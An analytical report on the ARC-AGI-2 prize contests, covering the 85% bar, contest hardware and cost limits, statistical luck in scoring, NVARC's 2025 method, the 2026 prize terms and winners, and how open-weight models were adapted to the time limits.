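The results for Claude Opus 5 show how hard this comparison is to interpret. At its maximum setting, the model scored at least 95% on the public set, where ARC Prize marks it as failing six of the 120 tasks, and 90.4% on the semi-private set. The gap of nearly five points is wider than the three that ARC Prize allows for outside systems, as would be expected if the model had benefited from seeing public tasks. But with only 120 tasks in each set, a gap of that size could easily be chance. At the high setting, the gap was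 about 2.5 points.

The 2026 contest provides better evidence against leakage as the main explanation. Four teams scored above 85% on the private set, which no outside party had seen, so a system can reach this level without access to the hidden tasks. Their programs were not the commercial models on the leaderboard, so the result doesn't rule out leakage for any of those models.

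## The 85% prize condition and how it was met

ARC Prize first set the 85% bar in 2024, for a $600,000 grand prize on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. None of the 1,430 teams that entered reached it, though the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest (ARC Prize, 2024). For 2025 the organisers switched to ARC-AGI-2 and raised the grand prize to $700,000 but kept the bar at 85%.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 contest rules give a reason for the 85% target. On the old puzzles, it lay between the average person's score of 64.2% and the 97–98% scored by the two people who had tried the hidden tasks, so a capable person could expect to beat it. The organisers can't have based it on human results for the new puzzles, because they announced the 2024 contest months before they began testing those puzzles on people. They probably kept it for continuity. By 2025 the number was part of the contest's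 identity, and judges of the paper award scored each paper on how much it raised the chance of anyone reaching 85%.

The prize threshold stayed at 85% when the tasks changed. The average tester scored about 60% on the new semi-private set, so a winning program had to beat that average by about 25 points. Nobody knows how many people could score 85%, because each participant tried only a few dozen test inputs.

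### What a winner had to do in 2025

The rules from Chollet and colleagues, together with the hardware limits that *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes, add up to the following conditions. The team's program had to:

- score at least 85% on the 120 private tasks
- run on Kaggle without internet access
- finish within 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 GPUs, which have 24 GB of memory each
- work through 240 hidden tasks in that time, because one run covers both the semi-private and the private set.

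The team also had to release all its own code and methods into the public domain before it saw its private score, and it could build on other people's work only if that work had an open-source licence. In 2024, MindsAI posted the best score but kept its code closed and gave up the prize. Under the new rule, a team that kept its code closed would never get an official private score.

Entrants report different workloads. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on a symbolic solver, gives 120 tasks in 12 hours. Case and Danger, who ran their own program on the contest machines, give 240. Only half of those tasks count toward the final score, but the program has to spend time on all of them. That leaves three minutes per task using the whole machine, or 12 minutes if each task runs on a single GPU.

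These terms ruled out the commercial models that passed 85% on the open leaderboard in 2026. A contest program could not call a model over the internet, and entrants could not include a model whose developer had not released its weights. A model with released weights would still have had to fit on the contest hardware. GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 a task when it scored 85.0%, about nine times what the contest allowed.

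### Three cost limits that don't match

ARC Prize valued the computing time for one submission at about $50. The corresponding published costs per task are $0.20, $0.42 and $2.50. The first two differ because they divide the same $50 by different numbers of tasks. Dividing by all 240 hidden tasks gives $0.21, close to the $0.20 that ARC Prize reported for the 2025 winner, and dividing by the 120 tasks in one set gives $0.42.

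The 2025 rules set an approximate efficiency condition of $2.50 per task for the grand prize. At that rate, a run would cost $300 for 120 tasks or $600 for 240, which doesn't match the $50 figure. The condition made no practical difference because the hardware was the stricter limit. Any program that finished in time on the contest machine spent far less than $2.50 a task.

### How much luck the bar allowed

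On 120 tasks, 85% is 102 tasks. The private set is only a small sample of the puzzles that the makers could have written, so a program's score on it depends partly on luck. If a program has the same chance p of solving any puzzle of this kind, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / 120).

At p = 0.85 this comes to about 3.3 percentage points, or four tasks. The table shows the resulting chance of passing for programs of different ability, assuming that the tasks are independent and that each is either right or wrong. Partial credit would narrow the spread slightly.

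| True success rate | Expected tasks solved | Chance of solving at least 102 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 79% | 94.8 | 6% |
| 82% | 98.4 | 23% |
| 85% | 102 | 56% |
| 88% | 105.6 | 87% |
| 91% | 109.2 | 99% |

A program with a true rate of 82% would therefore pass nearly one time in four, and one with a true rate of 88% would fail about one time in eight.

The more strong teams there are, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. If four teams each had a program with a true rate of 82%, and their luck were independent, at least one would pass about two times in three. But all the teams face the same 120 tasks, so their luck is partly shared and the chance is lower.

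Part of this variation comes from random choices the programs make as they run. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* found a standard deviation of 1.94 points across repeated runs of identical versions of one solver on the same tasks.

Teams also couldn't tell from the contest standings exactly how close they were to 85%, because the standings used the semi-private set. In 2025 MindsAI, by then part of Tufa Labs, scored 15.42% in Chollet and colleagues' standings but finished with 12.64% on the private set.

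### The 2025 contest and how NVARC won it

In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. ARC Prize (2025) announced in December that the grand prize remained unclaimed and that the best private score was 24.03%, at $0.20 a task. The winning team, NVARC, consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of the chip company NVIDIA.

NVARC did much of the work before the contest run. The team used a language model to write new puzzles and the code that generates their grids. It then took Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with four billion parameters, and cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens, including the ten colours and a marker for the end of a row. It trained this model on 3.26 million examples made from about 104,500 puzzles, roughly 90% of them synthetic.

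*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* sets out what the released version of the program does with each hidden task:

1. It makes 128 altered copies of the task's demonstrations by combining eight rotations and reflections with 16 ways of swapping the colours. It trains a small add-on to the model on these copies and starts afresh with the next task.
2. It prepares 16 views of each test input, again by turning, reflecting and recolouring the grid.
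3. For each view, it builds possible answers one cell at a time, and drops a partial answer once the model gives it a probability below 20%.
4. It turns the surviving answers back to the original orientation and colours, then checks how probable the model finds each one in eight new views.
5. It ranks the answers by how often the search found them and how probable they look in the new views, and submits the top two.

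The method relies on the puzzles' rules still working when the grid is rotated or its colors are swapped, as a rule like "extend each line to the edge" does. A right answer should therefore look probable in every rotated or recolored view, while a wrong one may look probable only in some. The 20% cutoff also keeps the search small, because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 100%, so at most five complete answers can survive in any one view.

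This program spends about 9 to 23 minutes on a whole task using one GPU. The average has to stay below 12 minutes, so NVARC had little room to use a larger model in the same way.

### New prize terms in 2026

ARC Prize changed the terms twice for 2026. In March, it announced on its rules page, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, that the 2026 contest would be the last official Kaggle contest to use ARC-AGI-2, so the grand prize would go to the top score, whatever it was. By June, ARC Prize had divided the money differently and moved the grand prize to the best written account of a solution.

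| Award | March 2026 terms | June 2026 terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | $425,000 (the grand prize) | $75,000 |
| Lower places | $75,000 across four places | $200,000 across seven places |
| Best write-up | – | $275,000 (the grand prize) |
| Reaching 85% | $200,000 bonus | $150,000 bonus |
| Total | $700,000 | $700,000 |

The March version added conditions to the first prize: open code, an interview, and an unspecified requirement about the type of solution. In the June version, judges scored each write-up from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria, and the team had to attach its code.

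ARC Prize had promised in its 2025 rules to hold an unclaimed grand prize for future contests. It kept the total at $700,000, but under the June terms only $150,000 depended on reaching 85%. Reaching that score was neither necessary nor sufficient to win the grand prize. The new terms made sense for a final year because they guaranteed that most of the money would be paid out. The larger prize for explanation also suited the contest's stated aim of spreading new ideas, since other researchers learn little from a high score alone.

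The technical conditions stayed much the same. Programs still ran offline on four L4 GPUs, and ARC Prize still required teams to publish their code before they received private scores.

### Four teams pass 85%

ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second.

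Chen's score is equivalent to 109.5 of the 120 tasks, 7.5 more than the 102 needed. A program with a true success rate of exactly 85% would score that high only about one time in 40. Chen's score is also within five points of the best commercial score on the matching semi-private set, and Chen's program ran on hardware that costs about $0.21 a task. Faisal does not give the other three teams' scores, so any of them may have passed more narrowly.

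The private set matters more in this contest than in earlier ones because entrants saw so many scores on the semi-private set. Faisal counts 98,208 entries across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes 189 scored runs by one team. About 10,000 disclosed scores were enough to leak information about the old private tasks, but teams saw no scores on the new private tasks during this contest.

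Under the June terms, the grand prize was for the write-up and the score earned the bonus, but news accounts confuse the two. Faisal describes 85% as the score that unlocked the grand prize, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the first grand prize went to Chen after that result. The rules offered the bonus to the first eligible solution, but the four teams shared it. An equal split would have given each team $37,500. Under the 2025 terms, the same four teams would have divided $700,000.

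### Better models or better methods?

Faisal attributes the year's gains broadly to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not explain how Chen's program worked or name a model behind it. The best evidence on what the contest hardware allowed comes from *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, in which Thang and Phuong, who also entered, tested three open-weight models on the semi-private set within the contest limits.

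| Model | Starting score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model | 28.96% (mean of four runs) | 34.86% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.81% | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | – | 56.67% |

NVARC's program improved only a little. Further training on 1,920 records of real tasks raised its mean score to 31.72%, and better use of the four GPUs raised it to 33.06%. Thang and Phuong also built 95,993 synthetic tasks, with checks that each one fully determined its rule, but no version trained on them beat the one trained on real tasks.

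Qwen3.8-27B is a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as NVARC's. It initially did slightly worse on the contest machine because it needs to write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. The machine's four GPUs can produce about 21 million tokens in 12 hours, or 62,000 for each test input, which is enough for only one long attempt per input. When the model ran out of tokens and had to answer immediately, it was rarely right.

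Thang and Phuong therefore started a long first attempt at every input before any second attempt. After each answer, the model wrote a short Python program for the rule, and the system ran it on the demonstrations. A program that reproduced them usually gave a correct second answer. Changes like these produced most of the rise to 44.03%, and training the model on its own successful reasoning produced a smaller part. ARC Prize had measured the original model at 42.4% with no time limit, so careful scheduling prevented nearly all of the drop in score that the time limit would have caused.

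Memory was the obstacle with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model has 125 billion parameters but uses only six billion for each token, because it sends each token through a few of its specialised parts, called experts. This makes it fast, but all the experts have to stay in memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, they would fill about 62 of the machine's 96 GB, which limits how many tasks the model can work on at once. Thang and Phuong removed the experts that mattered least for these puzzles, cutting each layer from 512 experts to 296. Together with more compact storage, this made room for 3.6 times as much working text. With a tool for checking its programs, the model reached 56.67%, although this score comes from a single run.

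Better open-weight models seem to explain part of the rise since 2025. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (February 2026) claimed a record for open-weight models of 34%, using a method that improves candidate programs by repeatedly rewriting them. Later that year, Qwen3.8-27B beat that score without any such method. But its weak start on the contest machine shows that a stronger model was of little use until someone had adapted it to run within the time limit.

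Models trained from scratch also improved. In 2025 ARC Prize gave its top paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about seven million parameters that scored around 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that in 2026 a 76-million-parameter model reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. This is higher than any score Thang and Phuong got from NVARC's model, which is about fifty times larger.

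Chen's result is still almost 35 points above Thang and Phuong's best. The two scores come from different sets, but the makers matched the sets for difficulty, and the gap is more than six times its standard error. The four winning teams must have found a much better model for the hardware, a much better way of using one, or both. Their code is public, so other researchers can now tell these explanations apart by running the same program with different models.
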